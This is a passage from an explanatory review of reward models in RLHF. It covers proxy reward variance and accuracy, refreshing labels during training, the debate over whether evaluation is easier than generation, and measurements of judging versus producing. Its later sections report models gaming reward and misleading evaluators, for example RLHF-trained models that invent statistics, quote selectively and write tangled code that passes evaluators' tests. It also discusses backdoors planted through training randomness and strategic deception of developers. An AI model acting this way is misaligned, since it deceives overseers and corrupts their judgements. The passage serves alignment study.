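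The researchers tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies, varying how many of the comparisons involved the policy's own outputs and how many came from a public dataset. They also built a reward with perfect accuracy and low variance by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. These are some of the rewards, all on the same scale:

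| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. Across the five proxies and the squeezed reward, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is largely due to including the squeezed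 reward, and it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. Training against proxies made the gold reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised the proxy score the most, but that model was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise correspondingly. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it involves no trade-off between accuracy and variance, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

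An approximation from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, shows how accuracy and variance combine. For one small training step on a single prompt, it amounts to

$$\text{change in gold reward}\approx\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}$$

where η is the step size, ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores, and each σ is the standard deviation of one set of scores. The squeezed reward has a high ρ and a very small σ for the proxy. All these quantities depend on the policy's current outputs, so a reward model can be a good teacher for one policy and a poor one for another. They also change during training. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the approximation mostly predicted improvement even while the gold reward was falling, perhaps because policies can suddenly collapse into incoherent or overlong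 text.

### Fresh labels during training

If the policy keeps moving to outputs that the reward model hasn't learned to judge, one remedy is to label some of those outputs and update the reward model. This could be efficient because optimisation makes the reward model's worst mistakes easier to find, as the example with invented citations shows. A random sample of 100 answers from the starting policy has less than a 10% chance of containing an invented citation. After best-of-1,000 sampling, 63% of the winners contain one, so an expert who checks three winners has a 95% chance of finding the problem.

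Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Using four rounds instead of one adds about 1.4βd to the gold reward. The extra rounds don't reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from random noise. The formula also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

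Ye and Benton tried this with detailed written feedback. They were interested in work where an expert can judge only a small share of the outputs. In one task, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A stronger model served as the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a critique of each output, then scored it out of 100. The proxy was a generative reward model built from the same model as the policy.

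The most successful version of the method works as follows:

1. The starting policy writes a batch of outputs, and the expert critiques and scores them.
2. The researchers fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for a few hundred steps.
4. The updated policy writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores those.
5. The researchers fine-tune the proxy on the new feedback, and the policy continues training from where it stopped.

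In the smallest version for stories, the expert judged 3,000 outputs at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on only a few examples made the proxy agree less with the expert.

Another version uses fewer resources by changing the proxy's instructions instead of its parameters. A strong model reads ten of the expert's judgements and writes a rubric for the proxy. The researchers generate several rubrics, keep the three that agree best with the expert, and average their scores. After every 50 training steps, the expert scores 100 outputs. If the expert's average score has fallen noticeably, the researchers collect new feedback and write new rubrics.

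The results are reported as the performance gap recovered, where the baseline is the policy before training and the ceiling is the same policy trained directly on the expert's scores. Training on those scores raised the policy's average by 39 points on stories and 18 on plans. The table also compares the number of expert judgements used with the number needed to reach the ceiling.

| Proxy | Stories | Plans |
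|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 8% | 39% |
| With rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With more feedback, fine-tuning closed the whole gap on stories too, with a third as many expert judgements as the ceiling used. Rubrics were no better than the untreated proxy on plans, and on stories they helped little after the first update. Even the untreated proxy's figures depend on some expert help, because the researchers used expert scores to find the point just before overoptimisation began.

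The fresh labels seem to have made the proxies more robust. The researchers trained a new policy from the start against each round's story proxy. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories. After several hundred training steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert better, and those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first didn't. A test on the starting policy's outputs wouldn't have shown this difference. The later proxies had also learned from more feedback in total, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the feedback being fresh.

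Written feedback may also matter. In every round, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps against a proxy with a scoring head trained only on the expert's scores, even though that proxy had as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. A generative proxy that learned from the expert's critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. But the proxy with the scoring head lacked both the expert's critiques and written reasoning of its own, so either difference could explain its failure.

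These savings still leave a lot of work for a human expert. The story figures imply roughly 7,500 expert judgements for the 80% result, which would take one person almost two years of full-time work at half an hour each. A human might also be harder to imitate than a model expert, particularly in the second task, where the proxy and the expert came from the same developer. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and say that runs with identical data varied significantly.

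### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer with a small budget might do better by choosing carefully which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, because their labels are the hardest to predict. This fits the earlier account of coverage, in which a comparison counts most when both outputs are equally likely to win. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each response's quality and uses it to choose the next pair.

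*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, tested a method that selects first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the gap in reward, and found that random choice was hard to beat at the same budget. Outputs sampled from the current policy may already be varied and relevant enough that further selection adds little. Uncertainty is also a poor guide to overrated outputs. The reward model in the opening example is confident about the invented citations, so a search for near ties would miss them.

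Ye and Benton also found no benefit from selecting examples. They chose examples from a pool of about 100 outputs at random, where the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or where the proxy and the expert disagreed most. None of these rules made the updated proxy agree better with the expert. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same examples than between the averages for the selection rules. The test was narrow because the examples went only into the proxy's prompt, which has room for five or ten of them. It doesn't show whether selection would help when fine-tuning on thousands of judgements, and the researchers didn't train policies to compare the rules.

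Selection looks much more valuable in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which repairs labels that a language model has already supplied. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the method then calculates how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice above the rejected output. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, while a gap near zero or below suggests a mistake. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends people the next most suspicious pairs to label. For the next round, it keeps the human labels and the best-fitting AI labels, drops many of the doubtful AI labels, and repeats each human label four times so that the majority doesn't outweigh it. It then trains a new reward model and looks for mistakes again.

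GPT-4o labeled a set of chat comparisons with 74.7% accuracy, and human labels for 6% of the data raised this to 89.6%. On Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen pair in the chat data, and about 5 times as much in the summaries. A language model judged policies trained on the corrected labels to be slightly better than policies trained on a full set of human labels.

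Selection can help here because it directs people to labels that are more likely to be wrong. About a quarter of GPT-4o's chat labels were wrong, so a person who checks 1,000 random pairs corrects about 250 labels. If half the labels in the suspicious group are wrong, checking 1,000 pairs from that group corrects 500. Ye and Benton's experts, by contrast, had no existing labels to correct, and the proxy could learn how the expert judges even from a critique of an output it already scored well.

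Selection was only part of the cause, however. When Xu and colleagues sent people the suspicious pairs but didn't repeat the human labels or drop doubtful AI ones, five rounds raised accuracy on the chat data only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline mixed human labels with GPT-4o's without either step, which may partly explain its poor results.

The team took the human labels from existing datasets and, before using them, reversed those that a reward model disagreed with (25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels). This probably corrected many mistakes, but it also made the reference labels easier for another reward model to predict, which may have raised the reported accuracy.

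For expensive comparisons, the method's main weakness is that it finds only mistakes that conflict with the pattern in the other labels. If GPT-4o consistently prefers clear wrong answers to unclear right ones, the reward model will learn that preference and give those labels large positive gaps, which puts them in the group the method treats as most reliable. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of that group, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch major misunderstandings of the task. It could easily miss a consistent error on a small class of difficult questions.

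## The argument that evaluation is easier than generation

Fresh labels help only when somebody can judge the outputs. Many researchers expect that somebody usually can, often on the grounds that "evaluation is easier than generation" (some write "verification" instead of "evaluation"). People use this slogan for at least three claims, which have different consequences for reward models.

The claim that evaluation is easier than generation sometimes means that people need less time or skill to judge an output than to produce one. When that is true of a task, many comparisons are cheap to collect even though the outputs are hard to make. Developers can then label more of the cases they care about, so the reward model has to extrapolate to fewer of them.

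The argument can also mean that a model needs less capability or less training data to learn to judge outputs than to learn to produce them. If so, a developer could train a good reward model on few labels, or use a judge less capable than the policy.

The claim can also be about distribution shift. A judge and a producer that learned from the same cases will both do worse on unfamiliar ones, but on this view the judge stays accurate further from those cases. This version applies most directly to a reward model that scores outputs nobody can compare.

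None of these claims implies the others. Most people can tell whether a soup tastes good, though few can cook well. A language model has read thousands of recipes but never tasted anything, so writing a decent recipe may be easier for it than predicting which of two soups people will prefer. With proteins, a model can be a better judge than a person, because it can learn from laboratory results which proteins will bind to a target, while a person can't tell by looking at the sequences.

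A judge can also be easy to train and still transfer badly. A spam filter needs far less data than a model that writes convincing letters, but it starts to fail when spammers change their wording. Conversely, a model might need a huge number of examples to learn the rules for checking formal proofs, then apply them to proofs far too long for a person to read. A judgement that is easy for people doesn't always transfer in a model either. Clymer and colleagues found that their reward model preferred blatantly disobedient answers.

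### Checking and finding

Computer science has a precise version of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. As the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many possibilities, but a finished grid is trivial to check. The gap can be much larger for a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables, where the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. Checking one set of values takes a single pass through the formula, but there are 2^100 possible sets, or about 10^30.

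A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a certificate, such as a finished grid, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Jan Leike, who led the 2018 paper on reward modelling, noted in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that most computer scientists believed P and NP to be different. If they are, some problems have answers that a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly.

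This supports the slogan less than it might seem to. The theory describes how the hardest cases scale, which may tell us little about ordinary ones. Somebody also has to supply the certificate. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and anyone who has both primes can check the product. Someone who has only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it comes from exactly two primes, and factoring takes far longer. *Generating Hard, Certified Elements of NP-Complete Sets* (1989) studies programs that produce a problem together with its certificate, so that someone who sees only the problem will usually fail to find any certificate. A producer who hides the working may therefore leave the judge with a harder task than the producer had.

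Certificates are also one-sided. Someone can prove that a plan contains a hidden message by revealing the message, but there may be no comparably short proof that a plan contains none.

### A different kind of evaluation

*Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) studies what a learner can build from samples of an unknown probability distribution. A generator produces new samples with about the same frequencies, while an evaluator takes an item and computes the probability that the distribution would produce it. Evaluation here therefore means computing a probability rather than judging quality. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) introduced this way of studying distributions and gave an example in which a learner can efficiently build a generator but not an evaluator. Naor constructed cases in which the reverse is true.

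An evaluator of student essays, in Naor's sense, would compute how likely students are to write a given essay, so it would score a common bad essay above a rare brilliant one. A language model can both generate text and evaluate it in this sense. It generates text by sampling one token after another, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Clymer and colleagues tested a rule close to such an evaluator, which picks the more predictable of two responses, and it often picked the worse one.

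*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) comes closer to the slogan. In this paper, learning to appreciate means learning to label new pieces of music as a listener would, given pieces she has already labelled as pleasing or not. Learning to create means learning to produce music like Beethoven's from samples of it. Xiao proves that if an efficient algorithm could learn to create in general, then one could also learn to appreciate in general.

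That is some support for the claim that models need less to judge than to produce, but only across all tasks taken together. Xiao also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some families of tasks creating is easy to learn and appreciating is hard. "Creating" here means imitating a source, which is different from writing something Alice would like. Xiao measures success on the same source of examples that the learner trained on, so the theorems don't address whether judging holds up better than creating under distribution shift.

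### Leike's case from everyday life

Leike's broader evidence comes from ordinary activities. A sport is worth watching only if most spectators can tell who is ahead and few of them could play as well as the players. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers can't spend as long judging work as their staff spend doing it, and Leike argues that promotions and dismissals would be essentially random if quicker judgements didn't work.

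Research is a harder test, and the most relevant one for Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team. The team planned to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend, while people focused on judging it. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

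Leike calls this an incredibly high rate of agreement for so little effort, and higher than the rate for OpenAI's own labellers. But 77% is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Labellers choosing at random between two outputs would agree only 50% of the time. Relative to chance, the committees therefore did no better than Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, who agreed 72.6% of the time. The reviews do contain information, and they take about a hundredth of the effort of writing the papers, but the agreement between committees doesn't show that the reviewers are right.

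Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Few buyers can test a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, and many bad ones are sold. If a program might be malicious, a reviewer can't safely run it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A malicious AI could also plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

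Leike adds that if people couldn't judge alignment research, human researchers would also be in trouble, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others. Critics replied that this overlooks a difference between human and AI authors, since people's proposals may contain honest mistakes, while a model trained to win approval may produce proposals whose flaws are the ones reviewers miss.

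### Judging with help

In a discussion of the plan, Leike distinguished a strong version of the claim from a weaker one. In the strong version, people can tell every good alignment proposal from every bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. Wrongly rejecting good proposals matters less, since a developer can use more computing power to generate more. Leike thinks the strong version is probably false, but if it were true, training on human judgements would in principle be enough to produce useful alignment research.

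The weaker version is that people are better at judging proposals than at generating them when AI assists with both tasks. Leike is much more hopeful about this version. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a model that writes an entire codebase, too large for people to evaluate reliably. If a second model points out possible bugs, a person only has to decide whether each one is real, which is much easier than finding it.

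Assistance won't help people evaluate everything. Suppose a model can predict the effects of new drugs but can't explain its predictions. Assistants of similar ability couldn't explain them either, and human trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike would discard work that lacks evidence people can check, even if it might be correct. This precaution is reasonable, but Leike admits it could be expensive.

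Leike wants developers to rely on generalisation as little as possible, because once nobody evaluates what a system does, they are "flying blind" and may not find out that generalisation has failed until too late. The plan still uses generalisation, because it can make careful evaluation practical. Assistance makes people's judgements more accurate, but if a judgement with several assistants takes hours, people can make it for a random sample of outputs and train a reward model to extend it to the rest. Since the sample is random, the unlabelled outputs are of the same kind as the labelled ones.

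Leike would keep supervising some outputs after deployment. Random checks are good at finding common problems. If a fault occurs in 5% of outputs and judges recognise it when they see it, 100 checks have a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once. The same checks would usually miss a fault as rare as the invented citations in the earlier example. If people can't judge some kind of output even with help, the reward model has to extrapolate to it from other kinds, which Leike hoped to avoid.

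### Do judges generalise further?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is much less worried about that situation. He argues that as AI systems improve, their alignment with human values is more likely to extend to new situations than their capabilities are, which is the reverse of a common fear. His reason is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about and should therefore generalise further.

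Millidge gives several reasons to think evaluation is easier than generation. A reward model is often just a small addition to a language model, which suggests that judging is simple once the model has good features. People write about their values constantly, so pretraining data contains plenty of evidence about them. Children know what they want long before they can get it, and Millidge thinks that few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Checking a proof is easier than finding it. Finally, an unsure judge can assume the worst, while an unsure agent still has to act and sometimes explore.

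Most of these arguments suggest that judging is easier to learn, but they don't show that it transfers further. The small size of a scoring head is weak evidence even that judging is easier to learn, because the head relies on a whole language model. The argument about caution does concern unfamiliar cases. The caution it describes resembles the pessimistic scores that Zhu and colleagues used, which subtract an allowance for uncertainty. But a judge can be cautious only when it detects that a case is unfamiliar, and the reward models that Bai and colleagues tested were confidently wrong about how US presidential elections work.

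Millidge's argument also fits some judgements better than others. It may be easy to recognise that a cure for cancer would be good, but a reward model might have to score a million lines of code that supposedly lead to one, before anyone knows what the code does. Millidge accepts that a policy could find outputs that exploit a reward model, particularly if the policy is unrestrained and much more powerful than the reward model. Sun, Yu and colleagues' results with reward models for mathematics give some support to the claim about generalisation, but not on the hardest problems.

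### Wentworth and Christiano

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the appeal to complexity theory is close to circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so checking them is unsurprisingly easier than solving them. As a counterexample from outside NP, he points out that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

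Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, replied that this compares two different tasks, since one requires a single example and the other requires a verdict on every case. When the solver and the checker have the same yes-or-no question, checking need never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 study that trained Atari agents from human comparisons, gave a more practical reply. Someone who asks for a program that stops and gets one whose behaviour is unclear can ask for a clearer one. To delegate work, people need to recognise clearly good results, but they don't have to classify every possible result. Christiano thinks the slogan rests on everyday experience, such as reviewing papers or recognising useful software.

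Wentworth answered that sending back unclear work fails when something selects for work that only seems clear. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that few people would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching problems would be enough for delegating work to AI.

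The argument then narrowed to flaws that somebody points out. Christiano agrees that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide one weakness anywhere and a defender has to look everywhere. But an AI assistant can do the searching, and in practice a person can confirm a correct report of a weakness quite easily. He had looked at some entries to a contest for deceptive programs and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

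Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because people would rarely notice flaws that are hard to verify, however common they were. Christiano suggested looking at areas where such flaws become known anyway. For example, if Alice can't convince anyone that a system is vulnerable, she can still prove it by breaking in.

Christiano has the stronger argument about individual flaws. But as another participant observed, fixing every flaw that an assistant reports doesn't show that none are left. Missed flaws can also distort comparisons, since a labeller who learns of a real flaw in one program may prefer the other, which has a worse flaw that no assistant has found.

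In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the pessimism of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every area of research and development, though Christiano says that most of the essay's points come without argument. Christiano is more cautious about reward functions, doubting that people could build one that an arbitrarily capable AI could safely optimise as hard as possible, and prefers methods in which the reward function improves along with the agent. Christiano also expects developers to keep training models as their abilities gradually increase, so a judge would not have to extrapolate from weak systems to very strong ones in a single step.

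### Work that only looks good

Wentworth used a counting argument to explain why selecting work for how good it looks is dangerous. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would convince a given reviewer that they contain a good alignment proposal. Exponentially fewer are both convincing and correct, because correctness is a further complicated condition they have to meet.

Another participant supposed that 2^200 possible proposals look promising and 2^100 of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 2^−100 chance of being correct, or about one in 10^30. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising wouldn't improve the odds.

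Christiano objected that the same reasoning would apply to human authors and that it ignores how good the reviewer is. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but argued that good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics can point out holes. The other participant replied that five years of study might cut the number of convincing proposals to 2^150, which would still be far more than the number of correct ones.

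The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that proposals are drawn at random. A model that has learned from human research doesn't choose evenly among all convincing documents, and the ones it is likely to write may be correct much more often. But optimisation can also make rare, overrated outputs common, as it did with the invented citations. Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the task is for the particular model and how hard its judges are to fool, and counting documents doesn't measure either.

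### Errors that judges don't know to look for

A judge can also go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth expects that in-depth research on almost any ordinary household product, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, would reveal faults that the buyer had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers who don't know to look for these faults can't reward manufacturers for avoiding them. Wentworth expects alignment work delegated to AI to turn out badly for the same reason.

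Seeing the results doesn't always help with evaluation. Wentworth imagines a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker. The product fails if any part is faulty, so a worker who sees it fail may still not know whether their own part was faulty.

One commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, mostly finding clever features they hadn't appreciated. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more basic objection that Wentworth is arguing against the claim that evaluation is easy, when the slogan is only that evaluation is easier than generation. A hidden fault in a refrigerator is evidence against the slogan only if designing a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault.

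Evaluation can be easier than generation and still produce unreliable labels for a reward model. Suppose a person can write a correct proof one time in a hundred and can pick the correct one of two proofs 60% of the time. Judging is far easier than writing for this person, yet 40% of their labels are wrong, and the reward model will learn whatever pattern those mistakes follow.

Wentworth similarly argues that if people can't check whether a system has a property it needs to be safe, they can't safely hand over the work of making it safe. One such property may be that the system isn't strategically deceiving its developers.

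### Relying on tasks that are easier to supervise

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute combine several of these objections in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to work out whether the next is safe. They argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, it could produce convincing but badly mistaken conclusions.

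They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a test on a weak, safe model implies about a stronger one. Training on human approval would leave mainly the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And future arguments may use concepts people can't follow.

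If human feedback on these tasks is unreliable, developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to supervise and hope the skill transfers. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. An agent might train by predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns only to predict bad measurements. Developers also can't tell whether the skill has transferred unless they can judge performance on the real task.

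Bowkis and colleagues point out that models' success at fuzzy tasks such as writing is poor evidence of transfer to tasks people judge badly, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers can therefore train models on it directly. They are less concerned about the shift from training to deployment, because developers can continue training on new cases. They think developers could justify relying on transfer either by understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or by improving assisted evaluation until people can check the real task.

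Assisted evaluation often divides a question into parts that people can judge, but Bowkis and colleagues see a problem in combining the answers. Suppose that ten studies find no sign that a model is hiding its goals, and that each had a 30% chance of missing the signs. The chance that all ten missed them is about six in a million if their errors are independent, but it could be close to 30% if the studies share one mistaken assumption. The team says that existing methods for assisting judges have no satisfactory way to account for shared errors like these.

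The paper contains no experiments, so it can't show how often such failures would occur. It proposes testing methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on finished research too recent to appear in a model's training data.

### Fewer expensive comparisons or safer extrapolation

If people find judging easier than producing, fewer comparisons are expensive. Extrapolating to them is also safer if learned judges stay accurate far from their training cases. Suppose a reward model has to cover 10,000 comparisons, and people can reliably make 9,000 of them. If the model gets 30% of the other 1,000 wrong, it makes 300 mistakes there. If assistance then lets people reliably make half of those 1,000, and the model's error rate on the rest stays the same, it makes 150 mistakes. It would also make 150 if people got no help but the model transferred better and got only 15% of the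 1,000 wrong.

A developer can confirm an improvement from assistance more easily than one from better transfer, because each comparison that people learn to make reliably provides a label for testing the reward model. Better transfer to the original 1,000 provides no such labels, so the developer would have to infer the improvement from other cases. However, people will probably learn to make the easier comparisons first, so the reward model's error rate on the remaining 500 may be well above 30%.

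If models also need fewer examples to learn to judge outputs than to learn to produce them, developers need fewer labels for the comparisons that people can make. This alone doesn't increase the range of comparisons people can make, or make the reward model more accurate on the ones they can't. If people could reliably judge every kind of output, a reward model would only have to save them labour, and developers could measure its accuracy against a random sample of human judgements.

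## Measurements of judging against producing

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a person or model judges outputs and how well they produce them. Its size depends on the task and on how researchers measure it, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about similar tasks without either being wrong.

### Pairs, selections and flaws

In the simplest test, a judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer and picks the correct one. Pairwise accuracy is hard to compare with the share of questions a model can answer, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A judge who knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 65% on pairs.

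Another measure is how much a judge improves the output by selecting among samples. Suppose that a model answers every question correctly with probability p, and that a judge has pairwise accuracy a. Keeping the higher-scoring of two samples then raises the chance of a correct answer by

$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

Using a judge with 75% pairwise accuracy to choose between two samples raises accuracy by 12.5 points for a model that is right half the time. The gain is only 1 point for a model that is right 2% of the time, because its two samples rarely include a correct answer.

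With more than two samples, the gain also depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose that a model is right 20% of the time and that two judges both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. Judge A overrates one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a quarter of the wrong answers to every question, and scores it above everything else. Judge B ranks answers perfectly on three quarters of the questions and exactly backwards on the rest. These are the chances that the selected answer is correct:

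| Samples | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 28% | 44% | 59% |
| 16 | 3% | 73% | 97% |

Judge A never adds more than about 10 points, and with 16 samples it does much worse than no selection. A test on balanced pairs would not distinguish it from judge B.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose among 100 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. The model ranked highest on RewardBench, which tests pairwise accuracy, but its choices raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.2%. Perfect choices would have reached 98.6%.

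Researchers also use the word "gap" in opposite senses. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it as the gain from selection, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as the shortfall from a perfect choice, so a better judge has a larger gap by the first definition and a smaller one by the second. With 16 samples, judge B has a gap of 53 points by Song's definition and 24 by Saad-Falcon's.

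Counting the flaws a judge finds in each output measures a different ability from choosing the better of two outputs. A reviewer who makes ten complaints about every output may catch every real flaw and still not help choose between them. Another reviewer may reliably prefer the better summary without being able to say what is wrong with the worse one. That reviewer could label comparisons for a reward model but couldn't help anyone else check an output.

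### Finding flaws with a model's help

In the experiment on missed errors that Casper and colleagues cite, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues counted flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The OpenAI team trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story took place in a video game.

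Labellers then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could, with no time limit. In half the cases they also saw eight critiques written by the model. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw.

With the model's critiques, labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the others. Labellers' average rating of the model's summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with help, so a reward model trained on assisted ratings would have learned from noticeably different labels.

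The team also put a model's abilities to generate, discriminate and critique on one scale:

- **Generating:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating:** the average quality after the model picks whichever of two answers it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the average quality after the model criticises both answers and people reject the one with the more serious valid critique.

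On summaries, choosing among several answers by either method beat taking a single answer, and discriminating beat critiquing. Discriminating also did better on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. The difference between them showed no consistent trend with model size. The summary results may mean that models detect some flaws they don't put into words, which would limit how much their critiques can help people. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might also recognise a careless labeller's writing style without noticing any particular flaw.

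These models are from 2022, and the task took people ten minutes at most. The experiment is good evidence that pointing out flaws helps people judge, but it did not test this on work that people find very hard to judge.

### Training on approval

The labellers in that experiment judged a model that hadn't been trained by reinforcement learning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training changes people's accuracy in judging a model's answers. It used two tasks with known answers and models of about 7 billion parameters.

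In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

The team trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This imitated the students, who wrote two or three simple tests per program. The reward correlated with a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did (0.59 against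 0.63).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

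The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, which led students to rely on running tests instead of following the logic. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but often failed the evaluator's first test.

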